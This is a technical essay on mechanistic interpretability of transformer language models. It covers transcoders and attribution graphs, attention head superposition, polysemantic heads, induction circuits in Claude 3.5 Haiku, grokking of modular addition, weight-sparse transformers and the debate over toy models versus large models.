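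$$m(x) \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i^{\top} x + c_i).$$

Each feature now has a vector $e_i$ that determines when it is active and a vector $d_i$ that it adds to the residual stream. If feature $k$ belongs to the transcoder of a later layer, the direct contribution of feature $i$ to its input is

$$f_i(x)\, \big(d_i^{\top} e_k\big).$$

The part in brackets is the same for every text. It is a virtual weight like those described in 2021, but it connects features instead of whole layers.

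Circuit tracing, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, uses replacement layers of this kind. It freezes the attention patterns for one prompt and produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which active features influenced one another and the model's answer.

Superposition is the reason to study one prompt at a time, even though the virtual weights hold for every text. In the pentagon, features 1 and 2 overlap by 0.31 even if they are unrelated. Overlaps like this give two transcoder features a nonzero virtual weight that serves no purpose. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, and say that avoiding them was their main motive for studying attribution graphs.

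Two lists of 34 million features have about $10^{15}$ pairs between them, and interference may affect a large share of those pairs. If only 100 features from each list are active on a given prompt, a researcher has just 10,000 pairs to consider, but the resulting graph explains only one answer. The 2021 tables, though enormous, applied to any text. Olah and colleagues regard interference weights as a central obstacle to finding circuits that describe a model's behaviour in general.

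### What the replacements leave out

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) collects several measurements of what sparse dictionaries miss. A sparse dictionary is a list of features learned by a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder or a similar method. When OpenAI researchers inserted a dictionary with 16 million entries into GPT-4, the model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. In GPT-2 small, autoencoders trained on general text lowered performance on the task under study by 40%, and those trained on the task itself by 10%.

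The GPT-4 result and the 94.5% that Bricken and colleagues reported are on different scales, so they can't be compared directly, even though the GPT-4 result sounds much worse. A small change in loss corresponds to a large change in a model's size or training. In the SoLU experiments, a difference of 0.01 nats was equivalent to about 5% of a model's size. A dictionary can therefore recover most of what a layer contributes and still leave the model much less capable.

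Researchers can make the totals add up by including error nodes, which represent the difference between the real activations and the reconstruction. But these nodes contain whatever the features failed to capture, so they explain nothing. Much of the errors' size and direction can be predicted from the original activations, which suggests that the dictionaries systematically miss some kinds of structure.

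Longer dictionaries reduce the error but take more compute to train. At the extreme, a dictionary would have a separate feature for every piece of text and be no easier to understand than the text itself. The training text also matters. Autoencoders trained on conversations had good features for refusing harmful requests, which those trained on general text usually lacked. Sharkey and colleagues also make the more basic criticism that such a dictionary describes the activations going into and out of a mechanism, while the mechanism itself is in the weights.

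Research in 2026 has not closed the gap, and the proofs derived from crosscoders still work only for single MLP layers. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether researchers need replacements at all. They report that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders produce, and they trace circuits directly through the neurons.

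If this holds up, it removes one source of error, because the neurons are what the model computes with. It would also partly vindicate the 2021 plan to study neurons one by one, as in InceptionV1. But a sparse circuit can still be hard to understand, because each of its neurons may respond to several unrelated things.

### Facts and the neurons that store them

Factual recall is an obvious test for any account of MLP layers. To name the sport that Michael Jordan played, a model has to combine "Michael" with "Jordan", since each name also belongs to many other people. Attention can bring the two names together at one position. In the lookup-table view of MLP layers, a neuron like the one for the German "die" could then respond to the pair and add "basketball" to the stream.

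The theory of superposition implies that reading facts from single neurons will mostly fail. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that language models store facts about people with only a modest public presence, including some of the researchers, who presumably come up in far fewer than one in a million tokens. GPT-3 has about 4.7 million MLP neurons. If it stores more facts than that, they can't each have their own neuron, and rare facts can share neurons with the least interference.

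A recent design for MLP layers may make facts easier to find. Its neurons are linear, and the only nonlinearity is a gate that selects a few of them for each token. Language models with these layers predicted text better than ordinary ones trained with the same amount of computation. In a small case study, groups of the neurons had related meanings, and interventions showed that they played a part in recalling facts. Researchers could interpret these neurons without first training a replacement for the layer. A full explanation of the layer would also need to cover how the gate selects neurons.

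### MLP layers that keep the algebra

Another option is to choose a nonlinearity that path expansion can handle. Sharkey and colleagues mention bilinear MLPs as an architecture of this type. A neuron in a bilinear MLP has two sets of input weights, $w$ and $v$. It multiplies the two results together and has no activation function:

$$n(x) = (w^{\top} x)(v^{\top} x).$$

If $w$ detects German text and $v$ detects the token "die", the neuron's output is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. It therefore does the same job as the ReLU neuron in the earlier table, but we can still multiply out the brackets. If the residual stream is a sum of parts $x_p$, then

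$$n(x) = \sum_{p} \sum_{q} (w^{\top} x_p)(v^{\top} x_q).$$

After one attention layer with 12 heads, the stream has 13 parts, so each neuron in a bilinear MLP has 169 terms. Each term can be written as a table of token pairs, much like a QK circuit, so a researcher could read this one-layer model from its weights without collecting activations or training a dictionary.

The number of terms grows quickly in deeper models. A neuron in the first bilinear layer multiplies two inputs. A neuron in the second can multiply two such products, which involves four inputs, and by the tenth layer the number is 1,024. The tables may also be as hard to read as the skip-trigram tables were, because the algebra doesn't prevent a neuron from serving several purposes. The method also explains only models trained with bilinear layers, not those that use ReLU, GeLU or similar functions.

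### Was the early success misleading?

Part of the researchers' defense is that they acknowledged the limits of their work at the time. The 2021 paper stated that its methods could explain only a small portion of a large language model. It also named superposition, noting that the MLP layers in the first half of a 50-layer model have about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so they must be "communicating in superposition" with the layers that follow.

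There is also little sign that starting with attention delayed work on MLP layers. The team was already stuck on those layers, and it published the SoLU paper six months later. Virtual weights and path expansion then proved useful for analyzing features, which suggests that the time spent on attention-only models also helped with MLP layers.

The early results made the problem look closer to a solution than it was. The clearest example is the SoLU paper, which announced in June 2022 that "we can now reverse engineer a 1 layer full transformer". Sixteen months later, many of the same researchers described a standard one-layer transformer as something they profoundly didn't understand. The two models had different activation functions, so the statements don't strictly contradict each other. But the earlier claim relied on neurons that seemed clear when judged by their strongest activations,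 a test the team later lost confidence in.

The attention-only models encouraged optimism about interpretability. Researchers could convert the weights of a one-layer model without an MLP into tables in terms of tokens, without asking what the model's internal units were. Once they added the MLP layer back, they had to answer that question first. They have since found millions of plausible features, but they still disagree about whether those features or the neurons are the right units to study.

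## Was attention itself as simple as it looked?

The doubt about neurons also applies to attention heads. Elhage and colleagues used the head as their unit of analysis because an attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs. But training can give one head several functions or spread one function across several heads. Researchers have since found heads that do several unrelated things. They have also had more trouble explaining why heads attend where they do than what they copy.

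### Skip-trigrams spread over several heads

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) presented a toy model of attention head superposition, in which several heads jointly carry out more patterns than there are heads. The researchers trained small one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams were more common than chance.

The researchers chose skip-trigrams that one head can't combine. Suppose the tokens are numbers and, when 0 has appeared earlier, 1 is followed by 4 and 2 by 5. A head that attends to 0 adds the same thing to the output whether the current token is 1 or 2. This is the same problem as with "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". When there were more of these skip-trigrams than heads, the models spread each one over at least two heads. They warned that studying one of those heads alone could be misleading.

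They didn't yet know what algorithm the models used. Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) reported that two heads are enough to handle a large number of such skip-trigrams without error. One head always attends to the current token and predicts as if 0 had appeared. The other attends to 0 if it is present, and then adds nothing to the prediction. Otherwise, it attends to the current token and cancels the first head's prediction.

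| Earlier token | Current token | Head A | Head B | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | raises 4 | attends to 0, adds nothing | raises 4 |
| 0 | 2 | raises 5 | attends to 0, adds nothing | raises 5 |
| 3 | 1 | raises 4 | attends to 1, lowers 4 | none |
| 3 | 2 | raises 5 | attends to 2, lowers 5 | none |

This led to the objection that if one copying head and one negative copying head can do the whole task, the model is dividing the work sensibly between heads, not fitting many circuits into too few of them. On this view, the researchers missed the division because they were counting skip-trigrams. Anthropic conceded that it was no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the best description. In practice, the trained heads divided the skip-trigrams between them, so neither had a single clear role.

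The solution relies on competition for attention, as Shlegeris's four strings do. The same solution would also let two heads predict "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" without predicting "keep in bay". The bug is therefore a limit of single heads, not of one-layer models.

A revised toy model in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) came closer to superposition as researchers understand it in neurons. It starts with five "true" attention features, each with its own attention pattern $A_i$ and OV weights $W_i$. The model has only two heads, and it learns how much of each feature to put into each head. If $m_i$ is the pair of numbers that describes feature $i$'s share in the two heads, and the rows of $X$ are the vectors at each position, the two heads together produce

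$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j} (m_i \cdot m_j)\; A_i\, X\, W_j ,$$

which then passes through a ReLU. The terms with $i = j$ are the ones the model needs. In the others, information from the place where one feature attends passes through the OV weights of another.

If the five pairs $m_i$ pointed to the corners of a regular pentagon, each needed term would have a weight of 1 and the unwanted ones 0.31 or −0.81, as in the earlier example with neurons. The arrangement the model learned strongly resembled those in *Toy Models of Superposition*. It tended to appear only when the OV weights were sparse, which makes unwanted terms less likely to affect anything. But the model received its attention patterns ready-made and only had to mix them. A real head must produce its pattern through softmax, and the experiment doesn't show that a real head could learn such a mixture.

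The evidence from language models is indirect. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained multi-token transcoders on an 18-layer model. A multi-token transcoder replaces an attention layer with many features, each of which moves information using its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. When the researchers restricted each feature to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret. Separately, one autoencoder trained on two layers together needed about half as many active features as two autoencoders trained on one layer each, which the researchers took as evidence that attention features extend across layers as well as heads.

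More than a year after the revised toy model, nobody had shown a specific attention feature spread over several heads in a real LLM. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) suspected that such features exist but wrote that they had "no confirmed example in a real LLM". They were looking for a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but becomes clear when a few heads are viewed together.

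### Heads with several jobs

It is easier to show that one head does several things. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. For each layer, they joined the outputs of its 12 heads into one long vector and trained a sparse autoencoder on it. Every feature then has a direction $d_i$ that divides into 12 pieces, one per head. The length of a piece indicates how much that head contributes to the feature:

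$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_{j} \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert} .$$

For each head, the researchers took the ten features with the highest share and read the texts that activated them. In 14 heads, all ten features were closely related. The other 130, about 90% of all heads, seemed to do at least two different tasks.

They checked one of these heads without the autoencoder. Head 2 in layer 10, counting from zero, appeared both to copy digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and to complete web addresses. They wrote artificial texts for each task and removed the heads in that layer one at a time. Removing head 2 hurt performance on both tasks more than removing any other head in the layer.

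The 90% figure is a rough estimate based on human judgment of ten features per head, and the researchers acknowledged that they could have missed a general pattern linking features that look unrelated. It also counts a head's tasks without measuring how important each one is, so a head devoted almost entirely to one task could still fall into the 90%.

A polysemantic head also poses a different problem from a polysemantic neuron. Luger and colleagues point out that a neuron writes along only one direction, so later layers need other neurons to determine which of its meanings applies. A head can write in many directions (64 in GPT-2 small), so it can keep unrelated jobs apart by itself, without superposition.

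A clear example comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Earlier research had identified a head that helps measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, the same head also connects the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and of years, such as "1" and "776". The head's queries, keys and outputs fall into separate clusters for the three jobs.

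### Are induction heads only induction heads?

Olah had a similar experience in Anthropic's early days, when he looked only at arithmetic expressions to study how language models do arithmetic. He saw patterns immediately, but across the full range of training text, the components he had identified often did mainly other things. He therefore distrusted explanations based on a narrow selection of text.

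In the discussion under Shlegeris's post, researchers from Redwood applied this argument to induction heads. They suggested that the 2021 account only described what some heads do on one kind of text, since the same heads also do an unknown amount of something else. Olah moderately disagreed. He thought that most induction heads are at least primarily induction heads, and that previous-token heads are an even clearer case of a head that does one thing. He based this on looking at what these heads did on many random pieces of text, though he admitted that he had not done this rigorously.

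Olah accepted that attention heads can be in superposition. He expected a large enough model to give each of its most important attention features its own head, while less important features share heads. An induction head might then have one strong job and some weak ones, which is hard to distinguish from having only one. He thought a head that mostly does induction was good enough for circuit research, because its other jobs would interfere only mildly.

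Kissane and colleagues' survey doesn't settle this, because it doesn't measure how large the additional jobs are. But two of their other results support Olah's distinction between a head that does several things and a head that researchers have described imprecisely.

Two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 small, which had seemed redundant, need different amounts of matching context. On repeated random tokens, head 5 gives about 70% of its attention to the expected token even when only one earlier token matches. Head 1 gives less than 30% in that case and more than 70% when at least two tokens match. The researchers then altered real text containing a longer repeated sequence so that only one token matched. Head 1's average attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5's was still 0.43.

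The other result concerns the circuit for choosing between two names, in which induction heads signal where the repeated name first appeared. Wang and colleagues had left open what this signal is. The autoencoder's features suggested that it records whether the name came before or after "and" in a phrase like "Mary and John". To test this, Kissane and colleagues replaced the output of the two layers that contain the induction heads with their output on a prompt that had other names and extra filler text, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". This preserved 93% of the layers' effect on the logit difference. Changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved just 43%.

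### The gap left by frozen attention

Circuit tracing freezes the attention patterns so that features influence one another linearly. As with the one-layer models of 2021, this doesn't explain why a head attends where it does. Its graphs also added up the contributions of all the heads, so they didn't show which heads had carried the information.

The omission mattered most when the interesting computation happened in attention. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph for this prompt strongly linked the earlier "Sally" to the answer. This amounts to explaining that the model answered "Sally" because it attended to "Sally", which leaves out induction entirely. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) acknowledged in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that this gap had made the graphs useless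 for many prompts.

Their remedy uses the fact that an attention score multiplies two vectors. They used sparse autoencoders to write each vector in the residual stream as a sum of features, where feature $a$ has strength $f_a$ and direction $d_a$. The score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ then becomes a sum over pairs of features:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{a}\sum_{b} f_a(x_i)\, f_b(x_j)\; d_a^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, d_b \;+\; \text{terms for biases and errors}.$$

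Elhage and colleagues had multiplied out the attention scores of two-layer models in the same way, using the outputs of first-layer heads as the parts. Those parts have no obvious meaning in a deep model, whereas a feature usually has a readable description.

The researchers also needed to find out which heads carried each link in the graph. The number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so they placed features at every layer. Each link then crosses only one attention layer. The drawback is that links through MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt under study.

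Other groups have tried to explain attention through features. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) look for the low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend to a particular token. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes a head by weighted rules about pairs of features. These rules resemble the skip-trigram tables, but with features in place of tokens.

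### Induction in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, Kamath and colleagues found the same two stages as in the toy models. Heads at the first "Sally" attend to "Aunt" and record that the previous token was "Aunt". Later heads attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" and copy the name.

At the first "Sally", the attention score came mainly from a feature for first names that matched a feature for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr". At the second "Aunt", the heads searched both for any name and for the name of an aunt or uncle. The researchers then removed the feature for names of aunts and uncles from "Sally", but only where these heads compute their keys. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. The researchers had to remove the feature in about 3% to 10% of the heads to get this effect, probably because other heads compensate when some stop attending.

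Matching by token still operates in a production model, as one of several reasons for the same head to attend to the same place. When "Aunt Mary Sue" appears in the first sentence and the text ends with "Aunt Mary", the model predicts "Sue". A feature for "Mary" matches a feature for "the token after Mary", which is the rule found in the toy models in 2021. The match between names of aunts adds to the attention score independently, and Kamath and colleagues saw several further contributions. They did not study the effect of position in this example.

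Luger and colleagues examined induction heads in the same model on a wider range of text. Heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in the middle layers match more loosely. One of these looser heads matches rhymes. In a poem, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" and predicts another line break. The query contains a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key contains one for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit just copies, as in 2021, so the loose matching happens entirely in the QK circuit. Other heads match words across languages, words with opposite meanings, or the first items of two lists.

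This fits Olsson and colleagues' guess that the same mechanism can match meanings as well as tokens, but it doesn't show how much in-context learning depends on such heads.

QK circuits can also check whether a property fits an object, a task researchers had expected other parts of the model to do. Kamath and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku judges whether a banana is yellow, some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and others do so when they don't. Replacing the "yellow" feature with "red" in the queries of these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". They found no clear evidence that the model first recalls the banana's colour and then compares it with the colour in the question.

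The method still explains scores but not the final attention pattern, which depends on how the scores at different positions compare. Researchers can look at the other positions by hand, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. Anyone who examines one pair of positions at a time will miss a rule such as "attend to 0 if it is present, otherwise to the current token." The same rule misled Anthropic in its 2023 toy model, and Luger and colleagues don't know how common it is in real heads.

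### Looking for a better unit than the head

By 2026, attention no longer looked easier to interpret than MLP layers. Luger and colleagues wrote that transcoders can imperfectly divide much of an MLP layer's computation into readable features, but that nobody knows how to do the same for an attention layer.

The most direct attempt is low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a Lorsa replacement for each attention layer of Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B. In the Llama model, about 32,000 small heads replace the 32 heads of a layer, and only 128 of them are active at any token. Each small head can write along only one direction, so its function should be narrower.

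Lorsa divides induction into units for particular cases, such as surnames, Italian text or the word "you". The unit for "you" draws almost equally on two induction heads in Pythia-160M. About 25% of the units are spread over several of the original heads. In Llama, three units together identify the first number in "36+62=", because only 36 activates all three. One is active for numbers from 27 to 43, one for numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one for numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8.

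In an automated test, Lorsa's units were about as easy to interpret as the features of sparse autoencoders. They scored higher in six of 24 comparisons, lower in three, and about the same in the rest. But He and colleagues could simplify only the output side. When they reduced the number of dimensions used for queries and keys, the substitute became much less accurate, so they kept as many as in the original heads. Explaining why a Lorsa unit attends where it does is therefore nearly as complicated as it is for an ordinary head.

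Jermyn and colleagues also tried to simplify attention patterns, explaining them through pairs of matching query and key features, each reduced to one dimension. They couldn't reproduce the patterns accurately with a reasonable number of pairs. In nearly every version they tried, almost all of the explanation came from roughly a thousand induction features, including ones for surnames and for syllables that begin with C or K.

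So many narrow units may not be an improvement. Luger and colleagues argue that copying may be one behaviour that needs many directions. If so, a method that allows each unit only one direction must break it into pieces. They found a possible example in a head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions. On ordinary text, it also picks out the relevant sentiment label or the next speaker in a dialogue. These could be separate jobs, but the head always seems to find content that the model has marked as relevant and copy it. Their best guess is that the head has a single, very general job, though they couldn't describe it precisely enough to test it.

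Another of their heads was hard to explain even after they had found part of its rule. In 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, one of them wrongly, the head attended from the country's name most strongly to the foreign city 98% of the time. The pattern was much less clear on ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had written features for Zambia at that position, and the later head responded to them. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. This is K-composition, the mechanism behind the induction heads described in 2021, but here the token at the attended position doesn't show why the head attends to it.

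## Would another starting point have served better?

Elhage and colleagues kept ordinary text and an ordinary vocabulary, and gave up size and the MLP layers. Other researchers made different trades.

| Starting point | What it keeps from real language models | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-only language model | Ordinary text and vocabulary | MLP layers and size |
| Real model studied on one task | Every component, trained in the usual way | Nearly all the text the model learned to predict |
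| Small transformer trained on arithmetic | Attention and MLP layers | Language |
| Transformer that converts into Python code | Heads that use one another's output | Ordinary training and much of the ability |
| Transformer with nearly all weights set to zero | The full architecture, trained on real code | Efficiency |
| Large commercial model | Everything | A complete account of how it works |

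### One task in a real model

Researchers found the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to choose between two names by studying the complete model on a narrow set of sentences. A head that seems to have one function in those sentences may have a broader one elsewhere. For example, McDougall and colleagues found that the broader function of one negative name mover is copy suppression.

In the comments on Shlegeris's post, Olah cited his own failed explanation of arithmetic as a reason to worry about studies of this kind. He admitted that he had investigated only casually, and he suspected that a good explanation existed but involved superposition. It bothered him that his partial account had misled him about the components in general, which he considered far worse than being incomplete.

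A researcher at Redwood mostly doubted that a real model observed on narrow text was better evidence than a toy model trained on that text. After skimming at least 10,000 passages of web text, he found that the two-name task, as Redwood had formulated it, was far from typical, so GPT-2 small had gained little in training from doing it well.

Olah replied that he might prefer the toy model. In a real model, other circuits share the components under study, so an explanation that works on the chosen text can fail on different text where those circuits become active. A toy model has no other training text, so researchers can test an explanation on everything the model learned to do. It may also have enough spare capacity to avoid superposition. If it doesn't, the overlapping features will show up as performance that the explanation doesn't account for. Nobody knows how closely a toy model's circuits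 resemble those of a large model, but Olah thought this limitation was at least easy to see.

Adhikari's experiment shows how serious that limitation can be. Two heads in one layer solved a stripped-down version of the two-name task, whereas Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small uses 26 heads of seven kinds for the full task. The explanation of the toy model may be correct and still not help us much to understand GPT-2. The comparison isn't exact, because Adhikari removed all the ordinary words, but a toy model trained on the full sentences might not learn GPT-2's circuit either.

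The Redwood researcher also gave a reason to study real models on narrow text. Sometimes people need to know why a particular model behaves strangely in a particular situation, and they can't learn that by studying a substitute. Even then, he expected the answer to depend partly on how the model behaves in other situations.

The attention-only models avoided part of this dilemma. Their training text was broad, and researchers could examine their heads on any of it.

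### A small transformer that adds

The best-known toy model trained on a narrow task does modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) used a 113-hour clock, on which 100 + 20 gives 7. Its main model had one layer with four attention heads and, unlike the 2021 models, an MLP with 512 neurons.

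They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon answered all of those correctly but failed on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking.

From the weights and activations, Nanda and colleagues recovered the following algorithm for adding $a$ and $b$:

1. The embedding places each number on several circles. On circle $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and the model stores the cosine and sine of that angle.
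2. The attention and MLP layers combine the two angles. If $\theta$ is the angle of $a$ and $\varphi$ is the angle of $b$, they compute
$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\,\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\,\sin\varphi,$$
$$\sin(\theta+\varphi) = \sin\theta\,\cos\varphi + \cos\theta\,\sin\varphi.$$
3. The output weights compare the combined angle with the angle of every possible answer $c$ and add up the results:
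$$\ell_c \approx \sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big), \qquad k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\}.$$

Each cosine is largest when $c$ is the correct answer. The model needs several circles because a single circle barely separates the correct answer from the next-highest-scoring answer. With only $k = 14$, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer eight places away scores 0.998. If all five circles have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and no other answer scores more than about 2.6.

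The evidence for this algorithm is unusually complete. The formula in step 3 accounts for 95% of the variation in the logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the predictions much worse, while removing all frequencies except these five reduced the loss by 70%. Nanda and colleagues also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, which raised the loss by only 3% and did not change the accuracy.

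Knowing the algorithm let the researchers follow its development during training. It formed gradually between about passes 1,400 and 9,400, while accuracy on new pairs was still low. Accuracy rose suddenly afterwards, as the model discarded what it had memorized.

This approach succeeded with neurons when neurons in language models were still poorly understood, which might favor it over removing the MLP layers. But a network with 512 neurons that needs only five frequencies probably doesn't need to store features in superposition. Researchers who started here would have learned to read neurons under conditions that don't hold in language models.

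The results also depend on the task and the training. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) notes that the Fourier transforms behind this analysis are specific to modular addition. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) notes that models can solve the same problem with a "pizza" algorithm instead of the "clock" above, and can run several algorithms in parallel. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that changing the training settings can change which circuit develops, but proposes that a single, more abstract algorithm underlies the different circuits.

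Multiplication took longer to understand. Models learned it just as well as addition, but the Fourier analysis that had worked for addition showed a mixture of all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that the model turns multiplication into addition by using exponents. On a clock with seven hours, for example, $2 = 3^2$ and $6 = 3^3$, so $2 \times 6 = 3^{2+3} = 3^5 = 5$. Once the researchers arranged the numbers by exponent, the frequencies became sparse and the neurons fell into clear groups. A network can therefore look unreadable because the researcher has described its inputs in the wrong way. This mistake is much harder to discover in a language model, where nobody knows the right description in advance.

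### Models built to be readable

Another option is to restrict a model before training so that people can read the result. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) divides the residual stream into separate variables. Each attention head reads a fixed choice of variables, attends to a single position according to a table of yes-or-no rules, and writes its result to its own variable. After training, software converts the model into a Python program.

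In a small demonstration with two layers of one head each, the program contained an induction mechanism. The first head copied the token from the previous position, and the second used that copy to find a match. Elhage and colleagues had needed attention patterns, composition scores and eigenvalues to identify the same mechanism.

The restrictions make training difficult. Friedman and colleagues knew a two-layer program that reverses a sequence of any length, and the restricted model could express it, but models trained from random starting points did not find it and got only about 24% of the tokens right. When the researchers set by hand what each layer reads and where the heads attend, two of three runs reached 99.9% and the third reached 80.8%. When they left only the second head's attention rule to training, accuracy was between 18.5% and 40.3%.

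The programs can also be long. The best one for sorting had 1,503 lines, or 635 after automatic pruning. Programmers can at least inspect it with an ordinary debugger, unlike a table of skip-trigrams.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) imposed a looser restriction. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. Their sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000, so each neuron had only a few connections.

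They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well with everything else fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. At the opening mark, one neuron in the first MLP layer detects that a quotation mark is present, and another detects its type. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value, which carries the type of mark to the end of the string. In the 2021 terminology, the head has simple QK and OV circuits, but both use information from MLP neurons, which an attention-only model lacks.

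Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. A long nested list should therefore cause an error, because the extra tokens lower the average. Suppose a nested list has two open brackets among 10 tokens, for an average of 0.2, and the model counts anything above 0.15 as nested. If the list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05, and the model closes it with one bracket instead of two. Gao and colleagues found that long lists did cause this error, both in this model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

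That result is good evidence that we can learn something about ordinary models from a readable one, at least for a simple task. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside an ordinary model, with learned translations between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. They called these results preliminary.

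Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. They studied only three circuits by hand, all of which looked simple, and each took about a day. Even the bracket circuit had so many connections to the rest of the model that they doubted they could have traced it without examples of the task. This approach still depends on narrow text, which worried Olah, though less heavily.

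In July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reported that researchers could explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models one at a time, but could not do so in the ordinary models they tested. The result for sparse models comes close to the standard Shlegeris set when he argued that understanding a parameter means knowing its role without consulting the others.

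Gao and colleagues hope to build readable models as capable as GPT-3 and then look for the same motifs in the most advanced models. Elhage and colleagues made essentially the same bet in 2021, but without MLP layers. The new approach could avoid the main weakness of the 2021 models, but its drawbacks would have been hard to justify before anyone knew how much trouble superposition would cause.

### Starting with a large model

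Researchers can also skip small models. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) worked mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They wanted to identify the concepts that the model could put into words at a given point, whether or not it was about to do so.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer at the same position and at later ones. It averages this effect over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

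$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Multiplying a vector from layer $\ell$ by $J_\ell$, rescaling it and applying the unembedding gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens roughly describe what the vector represents. If $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix, this would amount to reading the vector along the direct path, which Elhage and colleagues described in their smallest model.

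Gurnee and colleagues found that these representations do more than prepare words for output. In a calculation such as (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 appear among them. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe an experiment on a Spanish passage in which the researchers replaced the representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". The model then said the passage was in French but kept writing in Spanish. The experiment separates information the model can report from information it uses automatically. Nobody could have studied this distinction in a two-layer model that only predicts the next token of ordinary text.

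Large models also offer less certainty. Gurnee and colleagues don't know what causes a concept to enter this set of representations. Their lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results for the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable. They haven't established whether smaller models have anything similar, so whether findings carry over from large models to small ones is now an open question too.

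Nanda reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model. He expected the lens to help suggest hypotheses about unusual behaviour, but also to miss important things and produce many false positives. By comparison, researchers could check their explanation of the modular addition model on every possible input.

Computing requirements would probably not have ruled out the method in 2021, since Nanda said that it seemed to work with only ten short prompts. But it relies on treating the residual stream as a shared channel and the network as approximately linear, and Gurnee and colleagues trace the use of this linear view in transformers to Elhage and colleagues. The 2021 framework therefore helped with large models even in work that did not use its circuits.

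### The case against toy problems

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argued against toy problems in his 2023 series of posts, *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*. He thought researchers should judge interpretability tools by whether they help engineers with real systems, and that mechanistic research had relied too much on small models and simple tasks. He also thought explaining a network was much like writing a program that does what the network does. People can do this by hand when the task is simple, but we use neural networks mainly for tasks that nobody knows how to program.

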